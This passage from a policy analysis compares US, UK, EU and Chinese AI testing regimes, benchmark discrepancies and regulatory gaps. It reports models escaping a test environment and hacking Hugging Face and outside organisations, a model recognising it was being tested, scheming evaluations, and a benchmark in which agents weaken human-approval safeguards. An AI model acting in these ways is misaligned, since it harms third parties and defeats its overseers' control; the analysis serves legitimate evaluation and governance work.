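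CAISI's margins of error don't capture such effects. Its margin of 28 points either side of DeepSeek V4 Pro's 800 is based on scores from its own set-up. A model's score can change even within one institute. CAISI's full assessment puts GLM-5.2 at 21.4% on ExploitBench, with a standard error of 0.9, while the joint report on Kimi K3 later that month puts GLM-5.2 at 24%. The difference is small, but almost three times the stated error.

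Kimi K3's overall hacking score is less certain than the others because it is based only on ExploitBench, so CAISI gave it a wider margin of error. Still, no plausible margin would cover the gap between 32% and 76%.

### Private benchmarks and the choice of rivals

In DeepSeek's own tests, V4 Pro performed about as well as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old. CAISI found its performance similar to that of GPT-5, which was about eight months old. The results differed mainly because DeepSeek and CAISI used different tests.

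On GPQA-Diamond, a public set of difficult science questions, CAISI itself found almost no gap between DeepSeek V4 Pro (90%) and Opus 4.6 (91%). The gap was wider on two non-public tests. On PortBench, in which a model must rewrite a program in another programming language, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 44% and Opus 4.6 scored 60%. On a set of abstract puzzles from the ARC Prize Foundation, they scored 46% and 63%, respectively.

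A model may score lower on private tests than on public ones because its training data included the public questions, which is called contamination. Testers keep benchmarks private to detect this. But the private tests may also require different skills, or suit American models better for some other reason. Outsiders can't tell which explanation is right because they can't see the questions. DeepSeek also can't check whether a faulty task or a badly chosen setting lowered its score.

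CAISI's report addresses some of this criticism. CAISI committed to its list of benchmarks before seeing the results, so it could not have picked the ones on which DeepSeek did badly. It also reproduced DeepSeek's self-reported score on GPQA-Diamond, which makes a basic error in running the model unlikely. Neither step shows that the private tests are a fair sample of what matters. The best evidence of a real gap is DeepSeek V4 Pro's poor result on a public hacking test, which CAISI built from a university's training puzzles. CAISI estimated the model's score at 32% from a subset of the tasks, compared with 46% for Opus 4.6 and 71% for GPT-5.5.

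Public benchmarks can also give different results for the same model. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026), an analysis by a pseudonymous commentator, used two popular indexes that each combine many tests to estimate how far Kimi K3 lagged behind the US frontier. The Artificial Analysis index, which gives more weight to everyday agent and coding work, put the lag at about a month and a half. Epoch AI's index, which gives more credit for harder tests, put it at about five months. scaling01 found no results on hacking, biology or chemistry among the 35 benchmark results that Moonshot itself had published.

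Cost comparisons depend even more on which models are compared. CAISI reported in 2025 that one American model cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek's best for similar performance. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) identifies the American model as GPT-5 mini, a small, cheap model. In 2026 CAISI compared DeepSeek V4 Pro with GPT-5.4 mini and found that DeepSeek's model was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks, ranging from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive. Britain's AI Security Institute compared the same Chinese model with Opus 4.5, a large American model. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that hacking tasks cost an average of $0.28 with DeepSeek V4 Pro and $12.50 with Opus 4.5, about 45 times as much.

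All of these comparisons can be correct. A company choosing a cheap model for routine work needs CAISI's figure, while the British figure is more useful to someone worried about cheap attacks. But in 2026 both institutes counted only tasks that both models had solved. That leaves out money spent on failures, so a cheap model that often fails could cost more per success than in either institute's figure.

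The political use of these numbers has made them harder to trust. When CAISI published the 2025 evaluation, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said it showed why "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted". MeriTalk's *CAISI report finds American AI dominates, DeepSeek lags* describes the results as a preliminary snapshot and notes that the American models tested did not include xAI's Grok. CAISI compared three models from one Chinese company with models from OpenAI and Anthropic, which is too small a sample to support a general claim about American and Chinese AI.

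### British and Chinese results for the same models

The British institute's tests are the best check on CAISI's because both examined the same two Chinese models. Each institute matched each Chinese model with an earlier American one of about the same ability and counted the months between the two releases.

| | CAISI | British institute, short hacking tasks | British institute, simulated network |
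|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Like GPT-5, about 8 months behind (all subjects) | Like Opus 4.5, 5 months behind | Worse than Sonnet 4.5, a model 7 months older |
| GLM-5.2 | Like Opus 4.6, 4 months behind (hacking only) | Like Opus 4.6, 4 months behind | Like Opus 4.5, almost 7 months behind |

The two institutes used different hacking tasks and limits on time and attempts, yet both found that GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6, so a quirk of one benchmark is unlikely to explain the result. The longer lags on the simulated network also make sense, since a model can be good at single puzzles and still fail to carry out a long attack. But the institutes work closely together and both run tests with Inspect, so any flaw in how Inspect lets a model use its tools could affect both sets of results.

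Chinese organisations test American models too. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu et al., 2026), a report from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, covers eight Chinese and five American models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok-4. In its hacking tests, models quickly solved easy and medium puzzles but consistently failed those that needed long planning. Both the laboratory and CAISI tested models from Moonshot and Z.ai, but the laboratory used Kimi K2 Instruct and GLM-4.7, while CAISI used Kimi K2 Thinking and GLM-5.2. Developers release new versions so often that two institutes can test the same company's models for a year without testing the same version.

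The clearest overlap in scores involves Concordia AI, which monitors models from 15 developers. *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring*, a summary of its results for the third quarter of 2025, reports that the top score on Cybench had risen from 25% to 40% in a year. Concordia's monitoring included GPT-5, so if it ran Cybench on that model, GPT-5 scored at most 40%. CAISI gave GPT-5 73.5% on Cybench and DeepSeek V3.1 40%.

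On tasks of equal difficulty, the difference between 40% and 73.5% corresponds to about 250 points, a larger gap than CAISI later found between DeepSeek V4 Pro and Opus 4.6. Cybench contains only 40 puzzles, but a difference of about 13 is still unlikely to be due to chance. The testers probably differed in the number of attempts, the tools or the amount of computing they allowed, or in how they treated refusals. When DeepSeek V4 Pro refused a hacking task, as it sometimes did, British testers asked again. A laboratory that recorded the first refusal as a failure would have given the same model a lower score. An official who compared Concordia's figure with CAISI's without knowing such details might conclude that GPT-5 was no better at hacking than DeepSeek V3.1.

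The rankings agree much better. Concordia tested each model against 31 jailbreak methods and scored its resistance out of 100. Only the GPT and Claude families consistently scored above 80, which fits CAISI's finding that OpenAI's and Anthropic's models resisted jailbreaks far better than DeepSeek's. This agreement deserves some weight because Concordia, a Chinese consultancy, has no obvious reason to flatter American companies. Concordia also found that the risk of Grok escaping human control had increased sharply. CAISI had compared DeepSeek with models from America's two best-protected families, so its results are weak evidence about American models in general.

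The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), another Chinese tester, has published too little for outsiders to compare its results with other testers'. In July 2025 it graded 15 models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu (now Z.ai). ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* reports that two models were high-risk, nine medium, three low and one "controllable", but that CAICT withheld the names behind most of its results. CAICT also reported that one Chinese reasoning model produced harmful content far more often when testers tried to provoke it. This would confirm part of CAISI's 2025 report if the model was DeepSeek's, but CAICT did not name it.

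A more direct comparison may soon be possible. In November 2026 Concordia AI published an independent safety evaluation of a newer version of DeepSeek V4 Pro, the *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026). According to the report, DeepSeek commissioned and paid for the work but could not revise or veto the findings, and the payment did not depend on them. CAISI tested the April version, so differences between the two organizations' results could reflect differences between the versions as well as between the tests. DeepSeek publishes its models' parameters, so if CAISI can download the newer version, it could settle the question by running its own tests on it.

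### How settings, languages and judges move a score

The International Network has run three joint exercises to find out why testers get different results. In the first, in November 2024, members tested Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 405B on its general knowledge, its tendency to invent facts and its performance in several languages. They found that small changes in method could greatly affect the results.

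The second exercise, in February 2025, tested whether models that seem safe in English also behave safely in other languages. Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom led the exercise, according to *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2025). Members tested two open-weight models in ten languages, using more than 6,000 translated prompts covering crime, privacy, intellectual property and jailbreaks. The safeguards worked better in some languages and against some kinds of harm than others.

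The third exercise, in July 2025, covered AI agents. Its organisers wanted to improve testing methods rather than rank models, as *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025), from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, explains. They did not name the models. The United States was not listed as a participant in the second or third exercise, so neither directly checked CAISI's methods against those of other members.

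In one half of the third exercise, testers gave two agents about 1,500 tasks in nine languages to see whether they would leak sensitive information or help with fraud. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* reports that the agents behaved safely in only about 40% of English tasks. They did slightly worse overall in other languages, though on certain risks they did worse in English than in some other languages. A tester who worked only in English would have missed these differences.

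The choice of judge mattered more. People take a long time to read thousands of agent records, so testers often use another AI model to mark them. One AI judge's marks differed from people's marks on the same records about 23% of the time, and another's differed about 28% of the time. In most languages the AI judges were more lenient than people because they missed nuances and inconsistencies. If people would pass 40% of an agent's records, and all of the better judge's mistakes were lenient, that judge would pass 63%. Some of its mistakes were too strict, so the real effect would be smaller. But two laboratories that used different judges could still reach substantially different results for an agent that behaved identically in both.

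In the other half, testers from Britain, Australia and the EU ran two open-weight models on Cybench and a second hacking benchmark, then changed one setting at a time. Raising the temperature, which makes a model's output more random, reduced one model's accuracy but hardly affected the other's. Doubling the amount of text a model could process on each attempt, from 2.5 to 5 million tokens (pieces of words), barely increased the number of tasks solved. That is mildly reassuring, because two laboratories with generous but unequal limits might get similar results. The organisers warned that more capable models might make better use of the extra tokens.

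Faults in the test computers could have mattered more than any of these settings. The models ran into such faults on 13–40% of the tasks they failed. If a model solved 50% of all tasks and faults affected 40% of its failures, its success rate without the faults would have been at most 70%. It might have been lower, because the affected tasks could still be solved in other ways. A laboratory that never read its records would not know about the faults.

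An independent audit of Kimi K3 by Anzen Research found similar instability, with measures of misaligned behaviour and persuasion changing several-fold between two configurations. Some refusal results also depended on which company hosted the model, because the host's filters had blocked certain answers. Kimi K3 also almost always recognised that it was being tested, which is another reason to treat the results with caution.

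### Disagreement about what counts as safe

Better measurement would not settle every dispute. CAISI measures how often a model's answers match the Chinese Communist Party's talking points. Kimi K2 Thinking matched about 26% of them in Chinese and 7% in English. A Chinese laboratory could get the same percentages and see no problem, since China's own tests require politically acceptable answers.

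American and Chinese testers raised different concerns about DeepSeek R1. In the US, CAISI found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as American models did. In China, CAICT and Ant Group, a financial technology company, found that 6% of R1's reasoning touched on "sensitive categories", which may include more than politics. They called this a new type of content security risk and were worried about what the model might reveal while reasoning. Changing the model to satisfy one side might make it worse for the other.

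Disagreements about measurement and about values can look alike in a headline. To tell them apart, the two regimes could grade the same record of a model's answers. If their counts of harmful answers differed because one judge had missed something, the problem would be measurement. If they agreed on what the model had said but not on whether it was harmful, they would be disagreeing about values, and better tests would not help.

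American and Chinese testers have more in common on hacking and biological weapons. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), written by staff of Concordia and Z.ai, treats both as dangers that require limits agreed in advance. Some Chinese developers have also started to act on these dangers. In October 2026 Moonshot launched an upgraded Kimi model after limiting the model's ability to carry out cyberattacks, according to China Daily's *Moonshot AI launches upgraded Kimi model* (2026).

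Regimes still have to decide how much ability is too much. Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) found that no tested model had crossed even the yellow line for hacking, an early warning set below the red line. CAISI's reports on Chinese models measure how far they trail American ones but set no such line. A model's standing against its rivals doesn't determine whether it is dangerous, so neither kind of result can replace the other.

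Tse and colleagues would also set the limits lower for open-weight models, which their developers can't monitor or recall. Under that rule, an open-weight model and a closed one with the same hacking score could get different verdicts. When CAISI assessed GLM-5.2, four months before the framework appeared, Z.ai had published no results of its own on hacking, safeguards or resistance to hijacking.

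### What common guidance would fix

In 2026 the Network completed its first guidance document on good testing practice. According to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the document advises independent evaluators on choosing benchmarks, recording settings and scoring rules, improving elicitation step by step, and keeping logs that help them find faults. It builds on NIST AI 800-2, American guidance on automated benchmark tests of language models.

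A reader could probably have explained most of the gap between Concordia's and CAISI's Cybench scores if both had followed such advice and published the number of attempts, the tools, the token limits and how they treated refusals. The advice could also have prompted them to check whether a model needed a special prompt, as GLM-5.2 did for maths. The Network has published its document, so Chinese laboratories can use it too.

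But the guidance does not require everyone to use the same settings, and laboratories that know their set-ups differ would still have to measure how much this changes a model's score, for example by running the same open-weight model on the same public tasks. If the model scored 50% with one laboratory's set-up and 40% with the other's, the difference would be about 70 points on CAISI's scale. The laboratories could then try to correct for that difference when comparing other models. The third joint exercise suggests that such a correction would be rough, because a higher temperature hurt one model's performance and barely affected the other's. The laboratories would need to test several models and publish how much the correction varied.

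The Network's members had left open how much to publish. Canada's AI safety institute argues for openness about an evaluation's purpose and method, but would let evaluators withhold sensitive material such as successful jailbreaks or questions about biological weapons. Foreign governments would then still have the most trouble checking results on the most serious dangers.

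## Which AI models would go untested after a split

Governments can compare test results only if somebody has tested the model, and a split would remove some of the possible testers. In a hypothetical example, ten companies each release one important model. Five are American and keep their models closed. Four Chinese companies and one European company publish their models' trained parameters (weights). The United States, the EU and China could each test all ten models, giving 30 pairings of a model with a testing regime. Suppose the three governments then stop cooperating on tests altogether.

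| Pairs | Number | What would still allow a test |
|---|---|---|
| Governments testing models from their own territory | 10 | Domestic law or the developer's consent |
| Governments testing foreign open-weight models | 10 | Anyone can download the weights after release |
| The EU testing closed American models | 5 | EU law, if the companies sell the models in Europe |
| China testing closed American models | 5 | Nothing |

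American and European testers could download the four Chinese models (eight pairs), and American and Chinese testers could download the European one (two pairs). Some kind of test would therefore still be possible for 25 of the 30 pairs.

Chinese regulators have no official way to test the other five. American companies don't offer their closed models in mainland China, and the regulators can't make them hand over a copy. Chinese researchers still have some access, since the Shanghai AI Laboratory has published results for GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. But without the company's help, they would have to use the public interface with the filters on, and the company could close their account.

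A model needs only one competent tester, so a missing pair doesn't always leave a model untested. Each of the ten models has a home government that could test it, but that government may test for the wrong risks. China's compulsory assessment doesn't measure hacking ability, so foreign governments may know more than Chinese regulators about how well the four Chinese models can hack.

### Tests that come after release

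Only nine of the 25 possible tests would normally take place before release. The American government would test the five American models if the companies agree, and China would test the four Chinese ones if the developers launch a public chatbot. The EU may not receive a developer's report until release day, and foreign testers can't download a model's weights before the developer publishes them.

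A late test is less of a problem with a closed model because the company runs the model on its own computers. The company can add a filter, retrain the model or switch it off, and the change reaches every user at once.

An open-weight model is a set of files. A copy works without contact with the developer, and its owner can ignore every later correction. A hosting site can delete its page for the model but not the copies people have already downloaded. If 100,000 people download a dangerous model and 99% of them obey a request to delete it, 1,000 copies remain. The owners of those copies can also retrain them to stop refusing dangerous requests, which takes far less computing power than the original training.

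Testing a model after its release can still limit the harm. If testers find that a downloadable model is good at attacking a certain kind of software, they can warn the software's makers and users. They may also persuade the model's developer not to make the next version downloadable.

### If Chinese developers closed their models

The number of pairs without an official route depends heavily on Chinese companies continuing to publish weights. In 2025 Alibaba didn't publish the weights of Qwen3-Max, its largest model at the time. If all four Chinese companies in the example did the same, the number would rise from five to at least nine.

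| Route to a test | Chinese models open | Closed, but sold in Europe | Closed and not sold in Europe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government at home | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Foreign government downloads the weights | 10 | 2 | 2 |
| EU law | 5 | 9 | 5 |
| No official route | 5 | 9 | 13 |

American testers would lose the most. CAISI downloaded DeepSeek V4 Pro and other Chinese models and ran them on its own computers. With closed models, it would have to use the public interface or ask the developers for help. Chinese developers would gain the ability to repair or withdraw a dangerous model, but foreign governments would be less likely to discover the danger.

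### How secure the European route is

The EU's five tests of American models are less certain than the table suggests. Before August 2026, the Commission could only ask companies for access. OpenAI offered it, but when The Decoder reported on the talks, the Commission had not decided which EU bodies would use it. Anthropic was slower to give the EU access to Mythos, a model whose hacking ability had alarmed officials. According to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, Anthropic turned down a meeting with members of the European Parliament and the EU's cybersecurity agency, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice.

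Agence Europe reports that Anthropic offered the cybersecurity agency access to Mythos. It also reports that 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff work on AI safety. Since August the Commission has been able to demand access, but 40 people would struggle to test every important model thoroughly and read all the companies' reports.

The American government can also interfere by cutting access to AI models, as it did in June 2026. The EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, responded that Europe was "an economic opportunity, not a security risk", according to Xinhua's *EU official says Europe not security risk after US AI access cut* (2026). White reports that the United States had dropped the restrictions by 14 July, when a committee of the European Parliament questioned Anthropic about American control over access. If Washington stopped a company from selling a model in Europe, the EU would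 have a much weaker legal claim to test it, even though criminals elsewhere could still use it against European targets.

### Models that stay inside a company

The ten models in the example all reach the public, but companies also use models they haven't released, for example to write software or help train the next model. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) argues that this internal use is "upstream" of public release, because it shapes which products a company can later sell and how soon. A faulty internal model could introduce errors into its successor that a test of the successor might miss.

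The paper identifies three gaps in the oversight of these models. One is that companies can describe a model that does everyday work as research, which the law often exempts. Another is that regulators can't ask about a model until they know it exists, and they often depend on the developer to tell them. California's SB 53 partly addresses this by requiring large developers to send state officials regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. Those summaries contain the company's own findings, and the public doesn't see them.

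The EU's AI Act may apply more widely than its drafters made clear. Apollo Research, a British organisation that tests models for deceptive behaviour, argues that the Act could apply to an AI system used only inside a company, and even to a foreign developer whose staff in Europe use the output of a system run abroad. No court has tested this reading.

A geopolitical split would change little for unreleased internal models, because governments don't exchange tests of them now. It could still make the consequences harder to manage if an internal model attacked computers in another country and the two governments were not talking.

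### The EU's inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and data. Days later Anthropic said that Claude models had hacked three outside organisations during cybersecurity tests. Foo (2026) reports that both companies told the European Commission before they told the public, so the Commission learned of the incidents from the developers rather than from its own monitoring.

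The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after it gained its enforcement powers (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). The requests went to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia (Borak, 2026, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*).

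*EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) made the inquiries into two American companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, public in October. Both had already supplied documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). Virkkunen told the AI Act's scientific panel that in its first requests the office asked companies, among other things, whether they ran models in environments the models could not break out of. The panel held a special meeting on 9 October about loss of control, the difficulty of monitoring models, and AI systems that help build better ones, according to the European Commission.

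The Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information in November. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reports that the Commission asked how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor.

By 6 December the Commission had not opened formal proceedings. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that people familiar with the matter expected it to do so in December or January. A spokesperson said only that the Commission was assessing the companies' replies.

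The main legal obstacle is that the Act "does not apply to any research, testing or development activity" on a model before the developer puts it on the market or into service. Some lawyers argue that this exemption protects both companies because the incidents happened during tests. Stanciuc's account suggests that the Commission might answer that the companies failed to assess risks properly during their internal research.

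The wording partly supports the Commission. The exemption covers work done before a model's release, so it would be a poor defence for tests of a model already on sale. It also excludes "testing in real world conditions", although that phrase normally means a planned trial, and neither company planned to attack anyone. Under the Act's preamble, models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant duties, but the preamble is not binding, and a court may give more weight to the exemption itself.

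If the lawyers' view prevails, the EU could regulate a dangerous model once it goes on sale but would have little power over dangerous tests before then. If the Commission's view prevails, companies would have to show that their test environments are safe, even those in California. A European regulator would then have some oversight of activity that American law mostly leaves to the companies.

### Military systems and countries without testers

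Military AI is a larger gap for outsiders. The AI Act excludes systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, and China's rules for generative AI cover only services offered to the public. Armed forces usually test what they buy, and may do so competently, but rivals would not see the results and would have to guess how reliable the systems were.

Tests of civilian models are only a limited guide to what military models can do. Reuters reported in 2024 that researchers linked to China's army had adapted an early version of Meta's Llama for military use. An American laboratory could test the original Llama thoroughly without learning what the adapted version could do. Closer relations between the American and Chinese testing bodies would probably not change this, because neither military would want to reveal its weaknesses.

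Countries without a testing institute can often use foreign results for a well-known model, if the testers publish them. But a developer in such a country could release a closed model that neither the United States nor China had reason to examine, and EU law would not help if the company did not sell the model in Europe. Foreign testers may also overlook the local language, even though the International Network found that safeguards can work much better in some languages than in others.

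A split would make it harder for these countries to get help, but several of them could share an institute. They would not need American or Chinese approval to set one up.

### Risks that required tests leave out

A model can pass through all three regimes and still have a dangerous ability that nobody has tested well. According to Fortune (2026), the Commission counts threats to fundamental rights as a systemic risk, alongside the four dangers in the EU's Code. EU law requires developers to look for such risks, but good tests don't exist for all of them.

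Loss of control is the clearest example. *Boiling the Frog* (Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work by some of the same researchers, which found that public benchmarks rarely tested whether a model could evade human oversight, copy itself or develop AI without help. The paper also notes that several agents may each behave acceptably but cause harm together. Testing each agent separately would miss that harm.

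China is preparing a compulsory technical standard for AI agents that should cover their permissions and use of tools, human intervention in risky operations, activity logs and emergency shutdown. In Axios' *5 takeaways from Europe's tech chief on AI* (2026), Virkkunen says that the AI Act already covers agents and doesn't need updating. Even if she is right about the law, the EU needs tests that can detect the problem.

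These gaps would remain even if the three governments cooperated perfectly on their current tests. Cooperation would reduce the gaps only if it led someone to develop better tests.

### How far private evaluators can reach

Private organisations can sometimes test models that a foreign government can't. METR, a nonprofit in California, measures how well models can complete long tasks alone. Apollo Research looks for scheming, in which a model hides what it is trying to do. Both have tested unreleased models from American companies. METR has also red-teamed the internal systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own agents, according to *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026).

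Private evaluators can pass evidence between the United States and Europe fairly easily. The EU's Code requires independent evaluators in many cases, so an American company could send the AI Office a report it had already commissioned from METR or Apollo, and neither government would have to recognise the other's certificates. European officials would still have to decide whether the evaluator was competent and independent, and how much the company had influenced the published version.

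They have much less access to Chinese models. METR tested DeepSeek and Qwen models in 2025 and judged that DeepSeek's mid-2025 models were about as good at working independently as the leading models of late 2024. METR could run these tests because the developers had published the weights. Testing an unreleased or closed Chinese model would require an invitation.

American export law could make such an invitation hard to accept. Z.ai has been on the Entity List since January 2025 under its earlier name, Zhipu. METR might need a licence to share unpublished testing methods with Z.ai's engineers, for the same reason that American engineers worried about talking to Huawei in 3GPP meetings. Using a publicly available test would avoid much of this difficulty, but developers could prepare for it.

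Chinese developers can hire evaluators in China, as DeepSeek did when it commissioned Concordia AI. If a model tested this way were closed, an American official would have to trust both the developer and the evaluator.

Private evaluators also lack a government's authority. They can advise a company to delay a model but can't order it to, and the company can refuse to invite them back. They are therefore most useful for spreading evidence that a developer is willing to share, and can do little when a developer wants to hide something.

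### Whether developers avoid strict rules

If arbitrage were common, companies would keep models out of strict markets or move to places with weaker rules. Some companies hold products back from Europe. Axios reports that Apple decided not to release its new AI version of Siri there, and that EU regulators blamed Apple, not their own rules. Google launched its Bard chatbot in the EU in July 2023, months later than in America, after Ireland's privacy regulator raised questions. In 2024 Meta withheld image-processing Llama models from European users and complained that European regulation was unpredictable.

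These cases show that companies will delay or give up European sales to avoid legal trouble, but they offer little evidence about safety testing. The dispute over Bard concerned privacy, and Apple blamed competition law when it delayed an earlier set of AI features in 2024.

Safety tests also cost a company much less than delays do. Suppose a company earns $600 million a year from a model in Europe and would have to spend $5 million on safety tests. It would not give up the European market to save $5 million, but a two-month delay would cost it about $100 million in sales. Regulators who want to discourage arbitrage should therefore worry more about slow or unpredictable procedures than about the price of the tests.

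Refusing to sign the EU's Code is even weaker evidence. Meta refused entirely, and Bisconti and colleagues note that the main Chinese developers have generally stayed out. But a company that sells a model in Europe has the same legal duties whether or not it signs. Its refusal alone doesn't show whether it dislikes the Code's methods or hopes that regulators will accept less.

Companies rarely move because of safety rules. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in May 2023 that the company might leave the EU if it could not comply with the AI Act. Within days he said it had no plans to leave, and OpenAI later opened several European offices. Manus, a Chinese developer of AI agents, moved its headquarters to Singapore in 2025, but reports linked the move to American limits on investment and chips. OpenAI and Anthropic stayed in California after the state's rules took effect in 2026.

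Strict rules can also spread beyond the place that made them. The legal scholar Anu Bradford uses the term "Brussels effect" for cases where a company follows the EU's rules worldwide because separate versions of a product would cost more. In 2018, for example, Microsoft extended the main rights in the EU's new privacy law to customers everywhere.

In AI, tests are more likely to spread this way than safeguards. A developer that measures a model's hacking ability for the EU has measured it for every country, because the underlying model is the same. But the developer can easily use stronger filters in Europe than elsewhere, or release the model in Europe a month later.

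Chinese rules can also affect models used abroad. CAISI found that Kimi K2 Thinking sometimes repeated Communist Party positions even in English, which suggests that political training can stay in a model wherever people download it. A country's strictest rule may therefore spread without making the model safer.

### Whether strict regions have safer models

Arbitrage matters less if strict regulation doesn't make models safer. *Boiling the Frog*, by Bisconti and colleagues, offers a small test of whether it does. The paper measures whether an AI agent can be led step by step into doing something unsafe. The agent works on files in a simulated office. The user starts with harmless requests, such as summarising a policy or correcting a figure, and later asks for a risky change, such as removing the rule that a person must approve new software.

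The benchmark has 157 scenarios, of which 135 contain at least one risky request and 22 contain only harmless ones. The main measure is how often the agent leaves a file in a state the researchers defined beforehand as unsafe. An agent that refuses in words but makes the unsafe change anyway still fails. Fixed rules and a separate AI model judge the files without information about which agent edited them.

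The researchers tested nine models. The averages in the table give each model equal weight.

| Developer's home | Models | Range of unsafe results | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 3 | 20.5–92.9% | 45.5% |
| China | 5 | 20.6–87.2% | 42.5% |
| EU | 1 | 50.6% | 50.6% |

The differences among American models and among Chinese models are far larger than the difference between the two countries' averages. The models with the lowest and highest rates, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, both come from American companies. The only European model, Mistral's Devstral 2512, did worse than six of the other eight. Bisconti and colleagues conclude that a developer's choices seem to matter more than where it is based.

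A low rate of unsafe results can also mean that the agent does very little, so the researchers calculated a second score that rewards an agent for completing harmless tasks while avoiding unsafe changes. OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex came first with 68.5%, followed by Z.ai's GLM 5.1 with 62.7%. Devstral scored 10.7%. When the researchers ran GPT-5.3 Codex in OpenAI's own agent program, its rate of unsafe results fell from 23.1% to 3.8%, but it stopped making most of the harmless changes.

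The most worrying result came from scenarios based on the EU Code's loss-of-control category. The models made unsafe changes in 93.3% of these cases, and none had a rate below 70%. The scenarios tested whether an agent would weaken a written safeguard when a user asked, not whether it would try to escape. The researchers accept that the rate may be high partly because many of the requests resembled ordinary office work.

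The regional comparison has serious limits. One model can't represent the whole EU, and the researchers ran each scenario only once per model. The paper also gives Devstral's rate as 48.8% in its regional discussion but 50.6% in its main results, although Devstral's rank is the same either way. More importantly, the judge could not decide whether 66 of Devstral's 156 results were safe. The main measure counts these as safe. If all 66 were unsafe, the true rate would be 92.9%.

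A developer's headquarters is also a poor indicator of which rules apply to its models. The AI Act covers American and Chinese models sold in Europe as well as Mistral's. And when the researchers ran the benchmark, the Commission could not yet enforce the Act's duties for general-purpose models. So although the study gives no reason to think that European models are safer, it can't show that European regulation fails. A better test would follow the same companies' models from before August 2026 until well after enforcement began, and compare them with similar models not sold in Europe.

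## What testing links can survive between rivals

A government can work with a rival's testers without believing anything they report. American and Chinese laboratories can agree on what counts as a solved task without sharing secrets or relying on each other's honesty. But if an American regulator let a model onto the market because a Chinese laboratory had passed it, the regulator would be relying on that laboratory's skill and good faith to keep the public safe. Governments can also use the same methods, run tests together, exchange results or warn each other of accidents, each of which requires a different amount of trust.

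Sharing a test result requires trust on both sides. The recipient must believe the result, and the sender must accept that the recipient may exploit it. A warning requires little from the recipient, but the sender may have to admit an embarrassing failure.

### Common words and shared science

ISO and IEC, two international standards organisations, have had a joint committee on AI, SC 42, since 2017. It has an American secretariat and held its first full meeting in Beijing. American, European and Chinese experts draft its standards together, and each country's standards body has one vote. A draft needs the support of two-thirds of the participating members that vote, and fails if more than a quarter of all votes go against it, so neither the United States nor China can block a text alone.

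In 2022 SC 42 published ISO/IEC 22989, which defines more than 100 AI terms, and the European standards bodies have adopted it. An official who reads a foreign report on a model's "robustness" can use such definitions to check whether domestic testers mean the same thing by the word. The definitions don't include tests or pass marks. The committee is also working on standards for testing AI systems, but a standard usually takes about three years to finish, and a benchmark that took that long would probably be too easy for the models on sale by then.

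The standards committee has a legal advantage over a private workshop, because the exemption that lets American engineers discuss technology with companies on the Entity List applies to standards work. An American expert can therefore explain an unpublished but not especially sensitive testing method to Z.ai's staff with less legal risk in a standards meeting than elsewhere.

Scientists from rival countries can also agree on evidence without agreeing on a test. Governments commissioned the International AI Safety Report, which Bengio chairs, at a summit in Britain in 2023. About 30 countries, including China, nominated experts to advise on it. Time magazine reported that the United States backed the first full edition in 2025 but not the second in 2026. The report gives officials in Beijing and Brussels the same summary of published research. Its writers can't test an unreleased model, and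 they don't see what companies and intelligence agencies keep secret.

The Singapore Consensus is more practical and lists the safety problems that researchers should work on next, including how to measure risk. The first edition, in 2025, pointed out that Boeing and Airbus share safety information although they compete. Researchers at Huawei and OpenAI could put their names to the list because it commits neither company to fund the work or publish the results.

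### Ten governments without China

The International Network does more detailed work on testing than either group of scientists, but for a smaller group of members. These are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. They founded it in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. At a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, they replaced "safety institutes" in the name with "advanced AI measurement, evaluation and science", and Britain became coordinator. CADE's *International network refocuses on advanced AI measurement and evaluation science* describes this as a move away from institutional safety frameworks and towards rigorous, comparable measurement.

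The new purpose requires less agreement among the members, because governments that disagree about how much risk to accept can still agree on how to report a margin of error. The new name also suited the Trump administration, which had already dropped "safety" from the name of its own institute.

The Network met in Seoul in 2026, alongside a large machine-learning conference, as it completed its first guidance document. Some members also published answers to questions they had earlier left open. France's institute advises testers who are short of money to first identify the decision that a test might change, then run a cheap test, and pay for a thorough one only if the cheap one finds something. That could free staff to examine more models, but it could also make results harder to compare, since a government deciding whether to buy a model would choose different tests from one deciding whether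 to ban it. UK AISI reports that the members will focus on AI agents next.

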